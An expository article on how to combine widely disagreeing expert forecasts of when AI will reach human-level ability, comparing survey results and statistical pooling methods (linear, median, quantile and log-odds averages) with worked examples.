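# Combining expert forecasts of AI timelines that disagree by centuries

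## What experts have forecast and how far apart they are

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, usually the ability to do the work people now do. They come from surveys of AI researchers, standing panels of experts, websites where anyone may enter a prediction, and individuals who publish their own models. These forecasts differ widely. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of being able to do every human occupation. Roughly one respondent in seven said 20 years or less, about as many said 200 years or more, and a few said never.

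Anyone acting on these forecasts, such as a ministry planning its pension system or a student choosing a career, would like one answer instead of several hundred. A rule that combines several forecasts into one is usually called a *pool*, as is the resulting forecast. Different pools of the same experts' forecasts can be decades apart.

### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) loosely means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Survey designers add numerical thresholds to make the definition precise enough to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than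 five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

AI Impacts uses two other milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. If machines could take over only 999 of 1,000 occupations, FAOL would not have arrived. Both definitions depend on what machines could do, whether or not employers use them.

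A forecaster who gives a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100 has given three points on a *cumulative curve*, which shows the probability that the event will have happened by each date. The curve can only rise or stay flat. The forecaster's median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, here 2050. Headlines usually report this date.

The *odds* for a probability p are p/(1−p), and the *log odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 80% gives odds of 4 and log odds of 1.39, 50% gives odds of 1 and log odds of 0, and 20% gives odds of 0.25 and log odds of −1.39. The same change in probability shifts the log odds more when the probability is near 0% or 100%. A fall from 1% to 0.1% lowers the log odds by 2.3, while a fall of the same size from 50% to 49.1% lowers them by only 0.04.

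The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant 5% a year, the probability of the event within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This is less than 50% because each year's 5% applies only if the event has not already happened.

Three further terms describe how good a forecast was. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them happen. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The *log score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same person scores 0.22 or 1.61. Lower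 is better for both. The two scores differ most when something happens that forecasters thought very unlikely. If one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal (0.980 and 0.998), but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. This matters for AI timelines because many experts give near-term dates probabilities close to zero.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the answers of 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted. The team tried to email everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and one journal), and reached 18,459 working addresses. They offered $50 for taking part and described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to respond.

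It is hard to establish whether those 15% resemble the rest. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the same work, that most groups responded at similar rates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were an exception. They were somewhat less likely to take part, and those who did expected HLMI earlier, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that surveys of this kind may instead contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the forecasts too early. Neither effect looks large compared with the spread of the answers.

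Each respondent gave three points on a cumulative probability curve. A random half received *fixed-probabilities* questions, which asked in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received *fixed-years* questions, which asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure was 40 years, a mistake in an earlier survey that the team kept for consistency. The survey also chose at random which milestone each respondent saw. For HLMI, 1,714 people gave usable forecasts, and for FAOL, 774 did.

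*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers, before any curve-fitting or pooling. The answers under the fixed-probabilities format were as follows, in years from 2023.

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
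| 90% chance of HLMI | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
| 90% chance of FAOL | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |

The last column is the ordinary arithmetic mean, which can look implausibly large because some respondents typed "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues recorded such answers as 100 million years. About 390 people received the fixed-probabilities version of the FAOL question, so three such answers would be enough to bring the mean to roughly 770,000 years, and the other 387 or so would hardly affect it.

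The fixed-years answers are probabilities, so they must fall between 0% and 100%, but they are just as far apart. For HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 50%, the 15th percentile 10% and the 85th percentile 95%. For FAOL within 50 years, the median was 10%, the 15th percentile 0% and the 85th percentile 60%. At least 15% of these respondents therefore gave FAOL no chance within 50 years, while at least another 15% gave it a chance of 60% or more.

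The researchers did not seem to realize how far apart they were. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount", and only 10% "a lot".

To produce a headline forecast, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the probabilities at each date. The pooled forecast reached 10% for HLMI in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and for FAOL it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. A year earlier, the same method had given 50% dates of 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. The 50% date for HLMI therefore moved 13 years closer in little more than one year, after moving by one year between 2016 and 2022.

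### How much of the gap lies in the question

The pooled forecasts put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047 and full automation of labor (FAOL) in 2116, which is strange. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. The gap between the two dates is 69 years, and it was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey, so it is not limited to one sample.

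Differences between people cannot explain the gap either, because the questions were assigned at random and groups of this size should hold much the same beliefs about AI. Something in the questions must have produced it. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what, but they list several candidates. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may well make people more cautious. Some respondents may also have read "occupations" as including physical work and "tasks" as excluding it, or have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

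The survey data can't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters. If the FAOL group was allowing for wars and slow adoption, the two groups answered different questions and their forecasts need not conflict. If the concrete examples caused the gap, at least one group's answers are a poor guide to what its members would think on reflection.

The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities has a similar effect, even when the milestone is worded identically. In the pooled forecast, the chance of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years when respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and after 34 years when they named probabilities for fixed years. Adamczewski found the same pattern for retail sales. In the fixed-years format, the median answer was a 50% chance of automating the job by 2043, but in the fixed-probabilities format, 85% of respondents expected a 50% chance by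 then or sooner. Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts. Grace and colleagues' date of 2047 depends on their decision to weight the two equally.

In a rough comparison, experts disagree by more than the wording of the questions can explain, but the wording effects are still substantial. Asking about occupations instead of tasks multiplied the median wait for a 50% chance by 3.5, from 20 years to 70, and changing the question format multiplied the HLMI wait by 2. Among people who answered an identical question, the wait at the 85th percentile was about 7 times the wait at the 15th for HLMI, and about 10 times for FAOL. Someone who takes "20 years" from one article and "70 years" from another, and pools them as the views of two experts, may be mistaking a difference between questions for a disagreement between experts. Readers rarely get the chance to notice this because, as Adamczewski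 found, the HLMI date has circulated far more widely than the FAOL date.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The 2023 answers are no longer a good guide to what AI researchers believe. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026. The newer forecasts available come from other groups of people and use other definitions, so a change in the dates since 2023 doesn't reliably show that anyone has changed their mind.

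The nearest thing to a successor is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its eighth wave, from April and May 2026, used the definition of AGI above. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Supposing that this does happen, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

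The date of 2050 assumes that the panel reaches such an agreement this century. If we treat the panel's median answers as a single forecaster's curve, the overall chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%, and the curve doesn't pass 50% until the later 2050s.

The question also concerns what the panelists will agree on, which only indirectly measures what AI will be able to do. This kind of wording led to an error in reporting another LEAP question. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that events most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress, but the institute's report presented 23% as the probability of that scenario. The institute later restored the original wording, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can differ greatly, since a forecaster who is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario thinks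 it almost impossible that a majority will.

Crowd forecasts are much earlier. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive. In the summer of 2026, their combined date was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, the date was September 2027. The definitions do not obviously explain the gap between Metaculus and LEAP. Metaculus requires a general system to have robotic skills, such as assembling a complicated model car, while LEAP excludes physical work. That difference alone should make the Metaculus date later. But LEAP requires superiority in every non-physical occupation, which may be harder than passing any list of tests. The forecasters also differ, and this comparison lacks the random assignment that the AI Impacts survey used to separate such causes.

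The shortest timelines come from forecasters who work on the question full time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 10 that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated in a report that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

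*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many skeptics remain. The LEAP and Metaculus forecasts above are older than the METR report, and both might well give earlier dates if someone collected them again today. They might have been too late even when they were made, since *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that both AI experts and superforecasters expected less progress over the past 18 months than took place.

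At the long end, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* names Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. The median LEAP expert gives a 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived. Published forecasts therefore still range from next year to after 2100. Some of the 2023 answers gave waits of several centuries, but most newer surveys have not asked questions that would show whether anyone still expects them.

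Surveys also define the same terms differently. In a forecasting survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for "HLMI" was 2030, but the term there covers only cognitive tasks, so that date is not comparable with the 2047 of Grace and colleagues. Forecasts also differ widely between groups. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to American adults and to Anthropic staff. They found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

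### Three forecasters

Real survey data are awkward for comparing pools, because the wording effects and the "never" answers get in the way. A made-up case is cleaner. Suppose that three forecasters consider the same definition of AGI, and that their median waits are 10, 50 and 500 years. Suppose also that each believes in a constant hazard rate. Then the chance that AGI has still not arrived halves with every period of m years, where m is the forecaster's median wait, and the chance that it has arrived by year t is

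P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

For m = 10 this corresponds to a chance of about 6.7% in each year, for m = 50 to about 1.4%, and for m = 500 to about 0.14%. The cumulative curves pass through these points:

| Median wait | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 50 | By year 100 | By year 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 75% | 96.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 years | 12.9% | 24.2% | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
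| 500 years | 1.4% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 12.9% | 50% |

The two medians, 10 and 500 years until even odds, are further apart than most of the 2023 answers, though not absurdly so. The 10-year median is between the 15th percentile and the median of the HLMI answers. The 500-year median is well beyond the 85th percentile even for FAOL, but far short of "never".

The constant hazard rate is the less realistic part. It makes each forecaster very unsure about the date, because the wait for a 90% chance is about 22 times the wait for a 10% chance. In the survey, the median waits for a 10% and a 90% chance were 5 and 50 years for HLMI, and 40 and 100 years for FAOL, so the researchers' answers were proportionally less spread out. Many of them surely also believe the chance per year will grow as AI improves, which a constant rate rules out. A constant rate does let a single number describe each forecaster,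 and anyone can check the arithmetic with a calculator.

How strongly the three forecasters disagree depends on whether one compares their dates or their probabilities. The 500-year forecaster's date for any given probability is 50 times as far away as the 10-year forecaster's. At year 10, the 10-year forecaster's probability is 36 times the 500-year forecaster's, but by year 500 it is only twice as large.

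## Averaging dates and averaging probabilities

Grace and colleagues calculated their headline dates by averaging the probabilities that respondents gave for each year. They could instead have averaged the years at which respondents reached each probability, and the two methods can give very different results. For the three forecasters with median waits of 10, 50 and 500 years, the average of their medians is 187 years, while the average of their probabilities reaches 50% after 47 years.

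The difference is easiest to see on a graph of the cumulative curves, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. Averaging dates means drawing a horizontal line at 50%, noting the year in which each curve crosses it, and averaging those years. Averaging probabilities means drawing a vertical line at, say, year 100 and averaging the heights of the curves there. Repeating the first method at every probability, or the second at every year, produces a complete pooled curve. Adamczewski calls these horizontal and vertical pooling. Statisticians also call a horizontal average a quantile average, because a quantile is the value at which a curve reaches a given probability.

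### Pooling the dates

The arithmetic mean of the three median waits is (10 + 50 + 500)/3, or about 187 years, and the 500-year forecaster contributes 167 of those years. If that forecaster changed to 5,000 years, the mean would rise to 1,687. If the 10-year forecaster changed to 5 years, the mean would fall by less than two years. A wait can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit, so forecasters with long timelines can raise the mean without limit, while those with short timelines can hardly lower it.

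The median also determines the rest of the pooled curve. A forecaster with median wait m reaches probability p after m × log₂(1/(1−p)) years, so averaging the years at any p averages the m's. The result is another constant-hazard curve, with a median of 187 years. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives the general rule that when individual curves differ only in location and scale, their quantile average has the same shape as they do. The pooled curve therefore looks like the view of a fourth, rather skeptical forecaster. It gives AGI a 3.6% chance by year 10, although one of the three original forecasters gives 50%.

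The arithmetic mean of years is useless with real survey answers. Adamczewski concludes that it would put the date for any given probability of full automation practically infinitely far in the future.

The geometric mean of years does much better. It is the cube root of 10 × 50 × 500, or 63 years. Because it averages the logarithms of the waits, equal proportional changes have equal effects. Doubling any one of the three forecasts raises the pool by 26%, whether the forecast was 10 years or 500, and moving the longest from 500 to 5,000 raises it to 136 years. The survey's three "never" answers, each recorded as 100 million years, could lift its arithmetic mean to about 770,000 years. If the other 387 respondents all said 70 years, the geometric mean would be only 78.

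That robustness depends on the arbitrary choice of 100 million to stand in for "never". If "never" is treated as infinite, a single such answer makes the geometric mean infinite, and a single answer of zero years makes it zero. Adamczewski ran into problems of this kind and found that only the median worked for pooling the years given in the survey.

Another problem with averaging dates is that the answer depends on the units. Averaging the three forecasts in years gives 187 years, while averaging them in log years gives 63. One could also average the forecasters' yearly chances of 6.7%, 1.4% and 0.14%, which gives 2.7% a year and a median wait of 25 years. Nothing in the forecasts settles which scale to use. Vertical pooling avoids this choice, because relabeling the time axis does not change anyone's probability for 2050.

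### Why the median is the same in both directions

The median of the three waits is 50 years, and the median of the three probabilities also reaches 50% in year 50. With an odd number of forecasters, the two medians always trace the same curve. Because a cumulative curve never falls, a forecaster gives at least 30% by 2060, for example, exactly when that forecaster's curve reaches 30% in 2060 or earlier. If most forecasters meet this condition, the median probability for 2060 is at least 30%, and the median date for 30% is no later than 2060. If most do not, both statements are false. The same reasoning applies to any other year and probability.

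Adamczewski noticed the agreement in the survey data and suspected it was a theorem, but had not found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) had already shown that the two medians agree under certain conditions, and *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) proved it for any odd number of forecasts. With an even number, people usually average the middle two, so the result again depends on whether they average dates or probabilities. For the 10-year and 500-year forecasters alone, the "median" wait is 255 years if one averages dates and 42 years if one averages probabilities.

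The three curves in the example never cross after the start, so the median pool is the 50-year forecaster's curve. The other two matter only because one is earlier and the other later. The 10-year forecaster could move to 49 years, or the 500-year forecaster to "never", without changing the pool. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, describe the median as the most extreme form of trimming, which gives every value except the central one zero weight. This protects against respondents who type "infinity" into a survey form, but it also discards much of what sensible respondents said.

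### The linear pool

The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities, here with equal weights:

P(t) = [P₁(t) + P₂(t) + … + Pₙ(t)] / n.

Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) cites a judgment that most applications of combined probability forecasts still use this method.

The formula can be understood as a lottery over experts. If one of the three forecasters has the right curve and nobody knows which, we can choose a forecaster at random and draw an arrival date from their curve. The chance that the date falls within t years is then the average of the three forecasters' probabilities, which is the linear pool. Statisticians call this a *mixture*. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) interprets the weights the same way,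 as the probability that each forecast is the true one. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* explains that this requires one expert's probabilities to already take account of all the available information, the others to add nothing useful, and the good expert to be impossible to identify even after seeing the numbers. Whether disagreement about AI has this form depends on what the experts disagree about, and often it won't.

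The table compares the pools on the three forecasters. The first three columns of figures are waits in years.

| Pool | 10% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | By year 10 | By year 100 | By year 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of years | 28 | 187 | 433 | 4% | 31% | 84% |
| Geometric mean of years | 10 | 63 | 146 | 10% | 67% | 99.6% |
| Median | 8 | 50 | 116 | 13% | 75% | 99.9% |
| Linear pool | 4 | 47 | 375 | 21% | 63% | 83% |

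The linear pool reaches 10% and 50% before any of the others, but takes 375 years to reach 80%, about three times as long as the median pool. It also implies far more uncertainty about the date than any single forecaster has. It reaches 10% after 4 years and 90% after 868, a ratio of over 200, while the ratio for each forecaster is about 22.

The pooled probability depends mostly on the shortest forecast in the early years and on the longest in the late years. More than three quarters of the pooled 21% by year 10 comes from the 10-year forecaster, and replacing the 500-year forecaster with a 5,000-year one would lower that 21% by less than half a percentage point. At year 500 there is still a 17% pooled chance that AGI has not arrived. Almost all of it comes from the 500-year forecaster, because the other two are practically certain that AGI has arrived by then. Replacing the 500-year forecaster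 with the 5,000-year one would move the 80% date from 375 years to nearly 3,700. If the longest forecast were "never", the pool would level off at two thirds and never reach 80%.

The middle of the curve is much less sensitive to extreme forecasts. Around year 50, the 10-year forecaster gives a probability close to 100% and the 500-year forecaster gives one close to 0%, so the two roughly offset each other and the remaining forecast determines when the pool crosses 50%. Changing the longest forecast from 500 to 5,000 years moves that date only from year 47 to year 53. A headline with only the 50% date therefore reports the part of the curve that extreme forecasts affect least.

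The survey data have the same stretched shape. Adamczewski's reconstruction of the linear pool for full automation of labor reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843. For high-level machine intelligence, the 80% date is 2110. When Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions and took medians instead, the 80% date was 2103, earlier than either. For full automation, most respondents gave very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, and a minority who gave high ones pulled the mean above the median. By 2500 most were nearly certain, and a minority of doubters pulled the mean below the median. Adamczewski prefers the median for the headline curve, mainly because it gives the same curve whether one aggregates dates or probabilities, but reports very low confidence that it is an improvement.

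### Probabilities that add up

If two events A and B can't both happen, the linear pool's probability for "A or B" is the sum of its probabilities for A and for B, which isn't true of most other pools. This is because each expert's probabilities add up this way, and averaging preserves sums. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that the same argument works for any linear relation that holds for every expert's probabilities.

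An example from that post, recast in dates, shows what can go wrong without this property. Three experts divide their probability among arrival before 2040, from 2040 to 2060, and after 2060 (or never). The first gives 50%, 25% and 25%, the second 25%, 50% and 25%, and the third 25%, 25% and 50%. The linear pool gives each period one third. The median probability for each period is 25%, so the medians add up to only 75%. Taking medians of the cumulative curves and then subtracting avoids the shortfall, but gives the middle period 50% instead of 25%.

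*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a theorem by Dietrich and List that generalizes this point. Suppose a pool always returns coherent probabilities, bases the pooled probability of an event only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and returns the experts' own probability when they all agree. If there are at least three possible outcomes, the pool must be linear. The median meets the last two conditions but is not linear, so it cannot always return coherent probabilities, as the example shows.

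Linear pooling does not preserve relations that involve multiplication, such as a constant hazard rate. With a constant rate, the chance of getting through 20 years without AGI is the square of the chance of getting through 10 years. All three forecasters believe the rate is constant, but the rate implied by their linear pool is not.

### Why the pooled hazard rate falls

Write qᵢ for forecaster i's yearly chance of AGI and sᵢ(t) = (1 − qᵢ)^t for that forecaster's probability that it has not arrived by year t. The pooled chance of arrival in the following year, given no arrival so far, is

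q(t) = Σ qᵢ sᵢ(t) / Σ sᵢ(t).

This is an average of the three yearly chances, with each forecaster weighted in proportion to sᵢ(t). Each year, sᵢ(t) is multiplied by 1 − qᵢ, so it shrinks fastest for the forecaster who gave the highest chance, and the average drifts toward the lowest. From one year to the next, the average falls by exactly V/(1 − q(t)), where V is the variance of the yearly chances under the current weights. The drop is zero only if all the forecasters who still have weight agree.

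For the three forecasters, the pooled hazard rate starts at 2.7% a year. It falls to 2.0% after 10 years without AGI, 0.7% after 50 and 0.4% after 100, and eventually approaches the 500-year forecaster's rate of 0.14%.

None of the three forecasters expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall. The pooled yearly chance falls because each year without AGI makes the forecasters with shorter timelines less likely to be right. On the mixture reading, the 10-year forecaster starts with a one-third chance of having the correct curve. That chance drops to 21% after ten years without AGI and to 2% after fifty, when the 500-year forecaster's chance has risen to 64%. The flattening of a pooled curve therefore does not mean that AI research is expected to slow down. It is much the same thing as the long late tail, and a weaker version would appear even if every expert thought the yearly chance was slowly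 rising.

### Calibrated experts and an underconfident average

A linear pool can be underconfident even when every expert is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that a type of event happens half the time. One forecaster always knows the outcome in advance and says 0% or 100%, while another knows nothing and always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average is 75% every time the event happens and 25% every time it doesn't.

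Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that this holds generally for probabilities, and Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the result to forecasts of any quantity, including expected dates. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For a calibrated forecast X, the covariance of X with Y equals the variance of X. The covariance of an average of calibrated forecasts with Y is therefore the average of their variances. But if the forecasts sometimes differ, the variance of their average is smaller than the average of their variances, so the pooled forecast varies too little to be calibrated. In the example, the covariance is 0.125 and the pool's variance is 0.0625, so the frequency of the event moves twice as far as the pooled probability does.

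The theorem assumes that each expert is calibrated, that all of them start from the same prior (the probability they would share before any private evidence), and that at least two forecasts with positive weight sometimes differ. It does not assume that the experts' evidence is independent. "Underconfident" then means too close to the prior, which need not be 50%. Satopää and Ungar argue that medians have much the same problem. If several forecasters each reach 90% from different evidence, the combined evidence should support more than 90%, but any mean or median of their forecasts is still 90%. Extremizing is meant to correct this.

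For whole curves, the defect appears as too much spread. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, showed that a linear combination of well-calibrated distributions can only make calibration worse, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) found that linear pooling tends to increase spread. But Hora also found that when the experts are overconfident, an equally weighted linear pool can be better calibrated than they are, because the extra spread makes up for their narrow ranges. In data from training exercises, most of the gain came with the first five or six experts.

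Which result matters more for AI timelines depends on how well calibrated the experts are, and there is little reason to think they are well calibrated. In the 2023 survey, changing the question format doubled the pooled estimate of the wait for the same milestone, so at least one of the two randomly chosen groups must be miscalibrated. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined 530 experts in other fields who had answered questions with known answers from their own subject. Only 26% passed a conventional test of statistical accuracy. The theorem about calibrated experts is correct, but most experts do not seem to meet its main condition.

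### Tests of the two averages

If linear pools are too wide, averaging dates is an obvious alternative. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. For the three forecasters, the linear pool and the mean-of-years pool both have a mean wait of about 269 years, which is far beyond the linear pool's median because of the long tail. The standard deviation is 527 years for the linear pool and 269 for the mean-of-years pool.

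A narrower combined forecast is not always better. Suppose one expert expects AGI around 2030 and another around 2080, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 5 years. The quantile average is centered on 2055, also with a standard deviation of 5 years, so it puts nearly all of its probability on a period that both experts consider practically impossible. If the second expert's date were 2180, the average would be centered on 2105 with the same standard deviation. Cooke's main objection is that the uncertainty in a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the experts are. The linear pool keeps both peaks and has a standard deviation of about 25 years, but that isn't obviously right either. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* notes a 1981 result by Weerahandi and Zidek that, for simple normal priors, averaging probabilities is unsatisfactory when the experts' estimates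 are widely separated.

The evidence from actual forecasts is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both methods on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better than the linear pool, both where the pool was overconfident and where it was underconfident. Taylor and Meng later repeated the comparison with data up to 2023, using a score that extends the Brier score to whole cumulative curves. The quantile average scored 1.4% better than the linear pool for US inflation and about the same for US growth, but 1.3% to 2.9% worse on three series from the European Central Bank's survey. On forecasts of weekly Covid deaths, it was 5.5% better for the United States as a whole but 5% worse on average across all 52 national and state series. The median beat both methods on the 52-series average. *Forecast combinations* (2022) also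 reports Busetti's finding that quantile averaging does better than linear pooling when the individual forecasts have large biases.

Cooke's data seem to favor the linear pool much more strongly. Across 49 studies in which experts gave ranges for quantities with known values, a test at the 5% level rejected the quantile average as statistically inaccurate in 28 and the equally weighted linear pool in only 2. But the quantile averages were about twice as informative, by a measure that rewards narrow distributions. Cooke's overall score is the product of accuracy and informativeness, and on that the two nearly tied, averaging 0.14 for the quantile average and 0.15 for the linear pool. For someone planning against surprises, the large gap in accuracy probably matters more than the near tie in overall score.

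Nobody can run such a test on the arrival of AGI, because it happens at most once. Howerton and colleagues suggest that, when there is no track record, people should choose a method based on why they think the forecasts differ. Quantile averaging makes sense if each forecast is a noisy reading of one distribution, because high and low readings then cancel, while the linear pool makes sense if the forecasts describe different ways the future might go. AI timelines differ for both reasons. Part of the spread in the survey is surely noise, given how far the wording moved the answers. But if one person expects AGI in 10 years and another expects it in 500, their forecasts are unlikely to be noisy readings of a shared view that it will take 187 years.

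Epidemiologists have found that the time horizon also matters. According to Shandross and colleagues, simple linear pools tend to be too wide for forecasts a few weeks ahead, but a trimmed linear pool did best for longer-term predictions of Covid-19, where the individual models were more overconfident. AI timelines are much longer still, which is some reason to accept the linear pool's extra width, though epidemic forecasts are only loosely comparable to forecasts that cover centuries.

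## Averaging log odds

The linear pool hardly distinguishes an unlikely event from a very unlikely one. If one expert gives AGI a 10% chance by some date and another gives it 1%, their average is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the average is 5.05%, although that expert now thinks the event ten times less likely.

The *geometric pool* reacts much more strongly. It is the geometric mean of the experts' odds, which is the same as averaging their log odds:

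o(t) = [o₁(t) × o₂(t) × … × oₙ(t)]^(1/n),

where oᵢ(t) is expert i's odds that AGI arrives by year t. The pooled probability is then o(t)/(1 + o(t)).

Forecasts of 10% and 1% correspond to odds of 1/9 and 1/99. The product of these odds is 1/891, and its square root is about 1/29.8, which converts to a probability of 3.2%. If the second forecast is 0.1% instead, its odds are 1/999, the product is 1/8,991, and the square root is about 1/94.8, which converts to 1.0%. Lowering the second forecast from 1% to 0.1% reduces the geometric pool by about two thirds and the linear pool by less than a tenth. Adamczewski introduces the method with the same two cases.

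The same holds near 100%, where a change from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as one from 1% to 0.1%.

### The three forecasters again

The forecasters with median waits of 10, 50 and 500 years put the odds of AGI by year 10 at 1, 0.149 and 0.014. The cube root of their product is 0.128, so the geometric pool gives AGI an 11% chance by year 10, 57% by year 50 and 89% by year 100. The table compares this pool with two earlier pools and with a density version explained below. The first three columns of figures are waits in years.

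| Pool | 10% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | By year 10 | By year 50 | By year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 4 | 47 | 375 | 21% | 51% | 63% |
| Median | 8 | 50 | 116 | 13% | 50% | 75% |
| Geometric pool | 9 | 44 | 80 | 11% | 57% | 89% |
| Density version | 4 | 25 | 57 | 25% | 76% | 94% |

The geometric pool's 50% date is only 3 years earlier than the linear pool's, but its 80% date is nearly 300 years earlier. The choice between the two pools therefore matters little to someone who reports only the 50% date.

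By year 500, the geometric pool leaves about one chance in a million that AGI has not arrived, even though one of the three forecasters still gives even odds. The 10-year forecaster's odds have by then grown to about a million billion to one. Even odds are a log odds of zero, so the 500-year forecaster dilutes that confidence but does not counter it with negative log odds. Someone whose median is ten years probably would not endorse odds of a million billion to one, which come from extending a constant hazard rate through fifty halvings of the chance that AGI has not arrived. Odds that extreme would have had almost no effect on the linear pool beyond that of ordinary near-certainty.

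The pooled forecast is also proportionally narrower than any of the three individual forecasts. Its probability rises from 10% to 90% between about year 9 and year 105, a ratio of 12, while the ratio for each forecaster is 22. This narrowing is hard to defend if the forecasters' disagreement, by a factor of 50, is a sign that the question is difficult.

The geometric pool is narrow because its hazard rate, the yearly chance of AGI, rises over time. It goes from 1.1% in the first year to 2.2% after 50 years and 2.9% after 100, although all three forecasters believe it is constant. In the linear pool, the hazard rate falls. In the early years, the geometric pool resembles a forecaster with a median of 63 years, the geometric mean of the three medians. Later, it depends mostly on how quickly the 10-year forecaster approaches certainty.

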